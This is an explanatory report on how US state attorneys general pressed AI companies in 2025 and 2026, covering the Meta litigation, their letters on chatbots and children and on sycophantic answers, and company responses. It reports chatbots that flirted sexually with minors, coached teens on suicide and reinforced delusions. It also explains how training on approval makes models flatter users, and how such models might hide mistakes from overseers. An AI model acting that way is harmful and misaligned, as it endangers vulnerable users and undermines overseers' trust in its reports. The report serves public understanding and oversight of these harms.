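# State attorneys general and AI risk in 2025: chatbot harms, OpenAI's restructuring and what followed

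## What a state attorney general can do to an AI company

In 2025 the attorneys general of US states, the states' chief legal officers, began to press AI companies directly. Dozens of them signed public letters about chatbots that harmed children. Several opened investigations, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set safety conditions on the restructuring of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. By December 2026 several states were suing OpenAI. The attorneys general did not need a new AI law to begin any of this, because they relied on powers their offices had already used against cigarette makers, opioid manufacturers and social media companies.

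### The office and its independence

All 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories each have an attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, usually in partisan elections. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses one in Tennessee. The attorney general represents the state in court, enforces its consumer laws, supervises its charities, and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Many countries split these tasks between agencies. In England, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority does much of the consumer work and the Charity Commission oversees charities.

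The US attorney general is a different official, a cabinet member who runs the federal Department of Justice and whom the president can dismiss. State attorneys general do not report to that department. State constitutions and statutes create their offices, and the president cannot appoint, instruct or remove them. Federal law ranks above state law, so Congress could take away some of their power over AI by passing a law that displaces state laws, which is called preemption. Some in Washington have sought this since 2025. Unless Congress does so, a change in federal policy does not stop a state's investigation.

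### Deception, and the documents that prove it

Attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer protection law against technology companies, using state statutes that prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Details differ by state, but in a typical deception case the attorney general must show that a company made misleading statements about its product or withheld facts that mattered to customers. The state usually doesn't have to prove that any particular customer lost money. An unfairness claim covers practices that cause consumers serious harm they could not reasonably avoid, and it can succeed even if the company said nothing false. If the state wins, the court can order the company to stop the practice and refund customers, and can impose a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 under California's Unfair Competition Law and up to $5,000 under New Mexico's Unfair Practices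 Act.

The total penalty then depends on what counts as one violation. New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went to a jury in early 2026. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it had they known. The jury counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million. The count was not excessive, given that Instagram alone had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

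Another New Mexico jury found far more violations that September, more than 43 million, in a separate case over Facebook's privacy promises and the data that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, harvested from its users. The state argued that Facebook's statements had deceived New Mexico's entire population, users or not, and the jury agreed (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or roughly $580 per violation. Meta's lawyers object that the jury never found that any New Mexican had heard or seen the statements. Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction on appeal, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

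Even a penalty that no court would uphold can influence a company's decision to settle. When dozens of states sued Meta in federal court, Meta itself told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a sum legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Penalties can multiply in the same way for the maker of a chatbot with millions of American users.

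Section 230, a federal statute, shields social media companies from liability for what their users post. New Mexico avoided this defense by suing Meta over its own design choices and public claims about safety, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing from the state attorney general's office. An AI company has a weaker claim to the defense because its chatbot generates the answers itself.

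Deception cases depend on the difference between what a company told the public and what its staff knew. To find out what the staff knew, an attorney general can issue a subpoena or civil investigative demand, which requires the company to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit. The attorney general generally needs only some reason to suspect a violation and a relevant request. A company that objects must ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. The demand produces evidence but does not itself require the company to pay money or change its conduct.

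But evidence of this kind can decide a trial. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court cited a June 2019 Meta document reporting that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who gain children's trust in order to abuse them. It also cited a 2020 presentation with arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. At an AI company, the equivalents would be safety test results, conversation logs and employee warnings.

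### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an older and less predictable claim. The state must show that someone's conduct unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, such as public health, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. The court can then order the company to stop and to pay to repair the damage, which lawyers call abatement.

In New Mexico, the jury decided the deception claim, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim in August 2026. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the factories' pollution. Both sides had presented evidence that genes, family, friends and neighborhoods also affect a teenager's mental health, but Biedscheid still found that problematic social media use was a cause. His findings include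 testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, on how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's AI chatbots for sexualized exchanges.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for abating the harm and to make changes under court supervision for five years, including time limits for minors, an end to overnight notifications for them, and compliance reports twice a year. He did not require strict age verification. The New Mexico Department of Justice attributes this to judicial restraint and wants the legislature to act instead. Judges may well also hesitate to dictate how a company trains a model.

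Other courts have refused to extend the doctrine even this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid nuisance judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products.

### Charity supervision

Attorneys general also have a duty to see that a nonprofit's assets serve its stated purpose. They can use this power, called charity supervision, even if no customer was injured and no one made a false statement. To stop a sale, merger or change of structure, an attorney general must show that it would divert charitable assets from that purpose. Investors dislike waiting on a lawsuit, so the parties often accept conditions in return for the attorney general's agreement not to object.

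States have long used their power over nonprofits to oversee hospitals that wanted to sell themselves to commercial chains. Most AI companies are ordinary businesses, so this power doesn't apply to them. But a nonprofit controls OpenAI, which gave California and Delaware a say in its restructuring.

### Binding settlements and joint letters

Many of these cases end in a settlement. The state then doesn't have to prove its claims, and the company usually admits no wrongdoing, but the terms can still be binding. The strongest form is a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge approves and a court can enforce. The terms can be severe for a small firm. Minnesota sued High Light Vapes, whose e-cigarettes looked like highlighter pens, in January 2025, and by April it had a court order banning the company from doing business in the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney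 General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026).

Such judgments have limited legal effect. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, for example, does not give private parties a new right to sue over breaches or set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Families and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

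Attorneys general can jointly sign a public letter to a company or an industry, but the letter has no legal force. In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent AI companies a letter on behalf of 44 attorneys general. The association called it a "proactive notification" and acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

A warning letter can help a state later in court. New Mexico's statute, for example, allows civil penalties only for willful violations, and a chief executive will struggle to claim ignorance of a danger that 44 attorneys general have described in writing. But signing a letter takes almost no effort, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that those states will sue.

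### How states act together

The association behind that letter is a nonpartisan body for the attorneys general of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories. It gives them a forum, training and staff support, but it cannot commit them to anything. Each attorney general decides whether to sign a letter, join an investigation or accept a settlement, and each state sues in its own name, largely under its own statutes.

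In practice, a few offices handle most of a joint investigation and the rest join. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont, a mix of Republican and Democratic states, led the investigation of Meta. Working together spreads the cost for small offices and makes the investigation harder to dismiss as partisan. States can also hire outside lawyers. New Mexico, which sued Meta on its own, hired Motley Rice, a law firm whose founders had represented states against the tobacco companies in the 1990s.

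### From letter to settlement: tobacco, opioids and Meta

Attorneys general took their model from the tobacco litigation, although that began with a lawsuit rather than a letter. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted advertising restrictions, including a ban on cartoon characters.

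Early in the opioid cases, a coalition of 41 attorneys general jointly investigated manufacturers and distributors, serving them with investigative demands in 2017. Many lawsuits followed. After the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier deal, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and the Sackler family, who owned it, agreed to a settlement that Fortune (2026) puts at $7.4 billion.

Meta went through the whole sequence. In a May 2021 letter, 44 attorneys general urged the company, then called Facebook, to drop its planned version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook paused the project that September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on the company's internal research about harm to teenage girls. A multistate investigation opened in November 2021.

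Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta on 24 October 2023, 33 in a single federal case and nine on their own, according to Axios' *Dozens of state AGs sue Meta for misleading about risks to children* (2023). They accused Meta of designing features that hooked children, misleading the public about the dangers, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Meta answered that it had already introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families, and that the states should have worked with the industry on common standards.

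In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case before trial, and on 18 August a trial of four states' claims began in Oakland, California. Eight days later, with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still due to testify, the states announced a settlement. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also offer them a feed without personalized recommendations and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor with access to the company's data, systems and staff reports to a committee of attorneys general. Most of the obligations last ten years.

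Press reports give several figures for Meta, which cover different cases. The breakdown below of the multistate deal comes from Becker's Behavioral Health, a trade publication, and the Texas figure comes from JURIST.

| Sum | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $942 million | New Mexico alone | The $375 million penalty for deception and the $567 million abatement fund, both from the child-safety case |
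| Up to $17.1 billion | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | About $11.7 billion guaranteed over ten years, about $5 billion that depends on Meta's rivals, and $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica affair |
| About $18 billion | The same governments and Texas | The $17.1 billion and a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion |
| $25 billion | New Mexico alone | The penalty of October 2026 in the privacy case, which Meta has said it will appeal |

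The federal judge approved the $17.1 billion deal on 26 August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, although several announcements from that day describe it as awaiting approval. Meta owes the contingent $5 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a comparable amount. If they do, the daily limit on Meta's apps also drops to one hour. Florida and New Mexico did not join the deal.

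The Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls the agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside tobacco. Meta can afford it, since even the maximum, spread over ten years, comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits and the auditor probably matter more, because Meta can no longer withdraw them at will. But they came more than five years after the first letter, and AI companies replace their models several times in a period that long.

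### Washington in early 2025, and two meanings of "AI safety"

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal AI policy shifted from safety rules toward competition. On his first day he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Congress had passed no general AI safety law.

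People use the phrase "AI safety" for two problems. One is harm to users, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, gives dangerous medical advice or draws a child into sexual talk. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it in time. Loss of control could also harm people who have never used the product.

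Consumer protection law fits harm to users well, because these cases involve a customer, an injury and usually a public promise of safety that can be checked against the facts. It applies to loss of control over an AI system mainly when a company has misdescribed its own precautions. Public nuisance law could in principle apply to a system that escapes and does damage, but a court would normally want evidence of the damage or of an imminent threat of it. An attorney general can act earlier by supervising a charity, if the charity's stated purpose concerns the safe development of AI.

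Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it under their consumer protection laws of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Meta cases are a close precedent for the claims about teenagers, but neither they nor the tobacco and opioid settlements are a precedent for limiting self-improving models.

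## The August 2025 letter on chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. Eleven days later 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and much of the rest of the chatbot industry. Over the following months Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots. The companies were also under pressure from reporters, bereaved families and federal officials.

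### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta's staff and contractors used a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. It ran to more than 200 pages and had been approved by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters report carried by Global News. Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable or, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay. These limits made the document more damaging because they showed that Meta's staff had considered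 what to allow and what to forbid.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them, and it declined to release the revised version. The rule that most angered the attorneys general was already gone when they wrote their letter.

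In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* found Meta's chatbots holding sexual conversations with users, including children, sometimes in the voices of celebrities. Quartz reports that 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta about this in May. The August report then showed that the company had approved such behavior in writing. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti said in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that it is another matter when the people in charge adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming".

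Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation of Meta the day after the Reuters report, before the states acted. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the rules by 19 September and asked who had approved them. The attorneys general requested no documents in their letter.

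### Who signed and who received it

Two Republicans, Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, led the letter with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The 44 signatories came from 42 states, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The attorneys general of Alabama, Kansas, Maryland, Michigan, Montana, Oregon, Texas, Wisconsin and the District of Columbia did not sign.

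Some of the attorneys general who did not sign the letter were at least as active as those who did. Texas was already investigating Meta and Character.AI. Kansas and Montana, two of the eight states that did not sign, later joined the October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, as did six of the 42 states that signed.

The National Association of Attorneys General addressed the letter to 13 recipients: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. Some reports give 11 or 12 because they leave out a name or two. Luka makes Replika, so the letter went to 12 separate businesses. The attorneys general made the same demand of all of them. Most sell general assistants or search tools, but Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Replika sell companionship, so a rule against emotional attachment would threaten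 their whole business.

### The argument of the letter

The attorneys general argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a person "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". They said the chatbots' behavior appeared to break their states' criminal laws, but they cited no statute. Prosecution would be difficult because crimes such as soliciting a minor generally require intent, which a court would have to find in someone at the company. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who spoke to Reuters about the Meta document, saw a clear moral difference between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself, but said the question was not yet settled legally.

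Consumer protection law offers an easier route, and the letter refers to it too. The attorneys general wrote that companies benefiting from children's engagement have a legal obligation to those children as consumers. They added that the companies are in the best position to prevent harm because they can see how children use their products.

The attorneys general also drew on their own experience with social media, which had hurt children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough". The multistate lawsuit against Meta, for example, was still a year from trial when they wrote the letter. They expected the potential harms of AI, like its potential benefits, to be far larger than those of social media.

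The letter ends with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The threat is narrower than consumer protection law in many states, which a company can violate without knowing that it is doing harm. Taken literally, the threat would give a company a reason not to look for problems.

In their August letter, the attorneys general offered a general rule, "Don't hurt kids", and called it an "easy bright line". The rule is clear for sexual roleplay with an eight-year-old but harder to apply to a conversation with a suicidal teenager, because a chatbot that refuses to talk can also do harm. The attorneys general set no deadline, asked for no reply and listed no safeguards. They included all three in a second letter, in December 2025, about flattering and delusional answers.

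All the dangers in the letter are harms to users. The attorneys general did not mention loss of control, and they wished the companies success "in the race for AI dominance". In a footnote, they excluded the Meta document's rules on false statements and on demeaning people by race or other protected characteristics from the letter's scope, but added that many of the signatories would address them later.

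### What the companies changed

Within a day, a Replika spokesperson told 404 Media (*Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*) that the conduct described in the letter was "indefensible on any AI platform" and that the company had built its product only for adults. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media. Product changes are better evidence of the letter's influence than statements like these, and the first thing to check is when the changes were made.

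| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules |
| 15 August | Senator Hawley opens an investigation of Meta |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to the industry |
| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| 29 August | Meta announces temporary limits on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children |
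| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 17 October | Meta announces parental controls for its AI characters |
| 28 October | Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announce a bill on chatbots and minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sent its orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders were for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, but unlike the attorneys general's letter, they required the companies to respond. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they limit children's use. Its chairman,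 Andrew Ferguson, called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC". On this subject, federal officials who otherwise favored light regulation of AI wanted much the same thing as the states, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the states' letter.

### Meta

Meta announced its first change four days after the letter. It said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm or suicide with them, and would limit teenagers' access to some characters. Reuters (2025) presented this as a response to its own reporting. According to The Decoder (2025), minors lost access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", and a Meta spokesperson conceded that the earlier rules had been inadequate.

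Press reports are the best explanation for this change. Meta had begun rewriting its rules before the attorneys general wrote, and they had criticized it over sexual content, while much of the change concerned suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. That same week, *The Washington Post* had reported on tests in which Meta's chatbot coached teenage accounts on those subjects. In one test, which MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* also describes, the chatbot planned a joint suicide and brought it up again in later conversations. The letter may have sped up the change, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

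In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Meta executives Mosseri and Wang promised parental controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. They presented the controls as help for busy parents. But Meta's staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off by early 2024, and employees wrote in messages that March that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The messages are secondhand, since Zuckerberg wrote none of them, and Meta accuses New Mexico's attorney general, who obtained them for his lawsuit, of cherry-picking.

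If the messages are accurate, in October 2025 Meta adopted an idea that its chief executive had rejected 19 months earlier. By then the FTC had asked the company how it restricted children's use and informed parents, and the new controls would have given Meta something to report. Senator Hawley had also widened his inquiry to other AI companies after Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Federal inquiries therefore seem more likely than the letter to have prompted the controls, although competition may have contributed, because OpenAI had launched its own 18 days earlier.

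In January 2026, before the controls for AI characters had launched, Meta went further and announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to the characters, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its software judged to be under 18. They could still use Meta's general assistant. According to Mosseri and Wang's updated post, the company was building a new version of the characters and wanted the controls to apply to that version. This explains why Meta delayed the controls, but not why teenagers lost the old characters in the meantime while adults kept them.

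New Mexico's lawsuit is a better explanation. The employees' messages became public three days after the announcement, and the trial was due to begin in February. The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that New Mexico's attorney general, who had a trial date and the company's internal messages, influenced Meta more than the letter from 44 attorneys general did.

### OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI the day after the letter, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and coached him on how to end his life. OpenAI then announced changes that included parental controls, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025).

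Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. Linking also reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. But the teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent.

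The family's lawsuit is the best explanation for both the timing and the alerts, which respond more directly to what happened to Adam Raine than to anything in the letter. State officials still had some influence on the design. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping to inform the company's approach, and names no other state. Both had signed the letter, but they were also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, which gave them leverage over the company that the other signatories lacked.

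### Character.AI

Character.AI made the most drastic change, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters starting 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that cap in stages. It also introduced a new system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

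The company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It did not name the regulators, but the FTC and Texas were both examining it by then. It also said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern goes beyond the sexual content that the attorneys general had emphasized guarding against, and is closer to the families' complaint that the characters themselves draw children into dependence.

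Those families had been suing for a year. The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after talking to one of the characters. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company announced new limits on sexual conversations with minors the same day his family sued in October 2024. Two Texas families later accused it of psychologically abusing their children, and further suits followed. Filters had not stopped the lawsuits, but a ban would at least reduce the number of future plaintiffs. Together, the lawsuits and official inquiries therefore explain the decision better than the letter does. The Senate bill probably came too late to matter much, since Character.AI announced the ban only a day later.

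Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they had become emotionally dependent on. The ban left in place the design features that, in her view, create the same dependence in adults.

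## The December 2025 letter on flattering and delusional chatbot answers

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies again. Their August letter had mainly concerned sexual conversations with children. The new one covered adults too, and its main subject was chatbots that flatter users, agree with them too readily or reinforce their delusions. This time the attorneys general made sixteen demands and asked each company to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Six months after that deadline, the major companies had not published a reply.

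Two Republicans, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, led the letter with two Democrats, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts. They sent it to the same 13 recipients as in August. It became public on 10 December, according to Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025). President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the next day.

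### Sycophantic and delusional outputs

The Attorneys General (2025) use the word "sycophancy" for an AI model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". Such a model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better ones. Its answers can flatter users, but they can also validate users' doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive acts. The definition therefore covers both a chatbot that praises a bad poem and one that confirms a man's belief that his family is plotting against him.

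The attorneys general define a delusional output much more broadly, as anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", including answers in which a chatbot presents itself as human. In ordinary speech, the user has the delusion, but under this definition a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong has produced a delusional output.

The letter gives serious examples. A Meta chatbot told a retiree, "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU". Another chatbot reassured a troubled user that crazy people don't ask whether they are crazy. That answer is flattering and false, and it could discourage someone from seeing a doctor.

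### How training on approval produces flattery

A company first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, then usually refines it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. The attorneys general blame this second stage for much of the problem.

Suppose a user writes that he is quitting his job to sell his invention, which all his friends love. The model produces two answers. In answer A, it calls the decision brave and says that successful people trust themselves. In answer B, it says that friends are often kind about inventions and suggests finding out whether strangers will pay for his before he resigns. Answer B is more useful, but the raters have only a minute or two and cannot check whether the invention will sell, and 65 out of 100 prefer answer A because it is warmer.

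The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If the odds are 65 to 35 in favor of answer A, its score is about 0.62 higher.

The company then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from the original model. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, it chooses answer A 65% of the time, as the raters did. A weaker penalty can greatly amplify the raters' mild preference. With a weight of 0.2, the chatbot chooses answer A, which flatters the inventor, 96% of the time.

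The habit also spreads to other subjects. The reward model has learned that praise and agreement tend to score well, rather than anything about the invention, so it may reward both in conversations unlike any the raters saw, such as one with a user who believes he is under surveillance.

The attorneys general claim that RLHF favors answers matching users' beliefs over truthful ones, citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. The researchers found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which is a weaker claim. RLHF can also make a model less sycophantic if raters are told to mark flattery down.

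The attorneys general also cite OpenAI's account of a failure in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and concluded that this had weakened the signal holding flattery in check.

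The first of the sixteen demands is for policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, with mandatory training for everyone who provides human feedback. A company can train only the raters it hires, not the millions of users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The demand would therefore have done little to prevent the failure that the attorneys general cite, and giving users' ratings less weight would have done more.

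Researchers who worry about loss of control also study sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to win approval instead of doing what the approval was supposed to measure. A more capable system with the same tendency might hide its mistakes from the people overseeing it. The attorneys general's phrase about exploiting the quirks of evaluators describes this problem well, but they used it only when discussing harm to users.

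### The deaths and injuries in the letter

The attorneys general wrote that recent reports had "implicated" AI outputs in tragedies including six deaths. They gave ages and home states but no names.

| Who died | What news reports or the family describe | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A 76-year-old man from New Jersey | He fell on his way to meet a chatbot character that had invited him to New York | Meta's |
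| A 35-year-old man from Florida | Police shot him during a crisis that his father links to AI | ChatGPT |
| A 56-year-old man from Connecticut and his 83-year-old mother | He killed her and himself after a chatbot allegedly reinforced his delusions | ChatGPT |
| A 14-year-old boy from Florida, Sewell Setzer III | He died by suicide minutes after talking to a character | Character.AI's |
| A 16-year-old boy from California, Adam Raine | He died by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot | ChatGPT |

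They also listed domestic violence, poisonings, hospitalizations for psychosis and "other delusional spirals", without saying how many cases of each they knew of.

Most of the sources for this list are news reports, and none establishes that a chatbot caused a death. The attorneys general cite a federal judge's May 2025 order as their source on Sewell Setzer, but the judge was deciding whether his family's lawsuit could go ahead, and a court assumes the allegations are true at that stage. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. The Florida man had a history of serious mental illness, and the New Jersey man had been cognitively impaired since a stroke.

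The mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that same week, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to her son's delusions and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite known safety problems, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it was working on safety improvements.

The poisoning case in the letter comes from a medical journal. A man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and his doctors never saw the conversation. If his account is right, the chatbot gave him dangerous information, but it may not have flattered him.

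The number of cases can't show whether chatbots caused the harm, because hundreds of millions of people use them and some would have died by suicide or become psychotic anyway. Conversation logs are better evidence because they show what the chatbot told someone at the critical moment, but they can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot. The attorneys general wrote that chatbots had also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities", which is hard to establish from press reports because an illness can go undiagnosed for years.

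The evidence on children has a different weakness. The attorneys general list ten kinds of conversation, including one in which a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from parents. Most come from tests of Character.AI by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, whose researchers used accounts registered to children, although the attorneys general describe them as conversations that parents had reported. The tests show what the service could produce, but not how often real children saw it, and they are not evidence about the other companies that received the letter. The attorneys general added that many of their offices had received similar complaints, but again gave no number.

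### The sixteen demands

The demands overlap, and most fall into seven groups. Some resemble what AI safety researchers ask of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Others come from product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous goods.

| Subject | What a company would have to do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results before rollout | AI safety proposals |
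| Outside audits | Accept independent audits that regulators can review, and let academics and civil society groups test models before release | AI safety proposals |
| Recall | Withdraw a product if the company cannot stem dangerous outputs | Product liability |
| Incident reporting | Log incidents publicly, set response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, and notify users who were exposed | Both |
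| Warnings | Keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where the user types | Product liability |
| Revenue and safety | Keep revenue goals out of safety decisions, name the executives responsible, and protect staff who raise concerns | AI safety proposals |
| Children | Adapt conversations to the user's age, and block outputs that encourage grooming, self-harm or secrecy from parents | Child protection law |

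The attorneys general asked for "reasonable and appropriate" tests but did not say what a model must score to pass. One simple test is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. Such a test would miss delusions that build up over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

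The section on audits comes closest to what AI safety researchers want. They have long argued that outsiders should test frontier models before release, for example to see whether they can help make biological weapons or escape human control. The attorneys general wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish without the company's approval. The audits were not limited to flattery, so under the letter's wording an auditor could also test for loss of control, although nothing else in the letter suggests that the attorneys general had this in mind.

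The demand to protect staff also has a precedent. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk.

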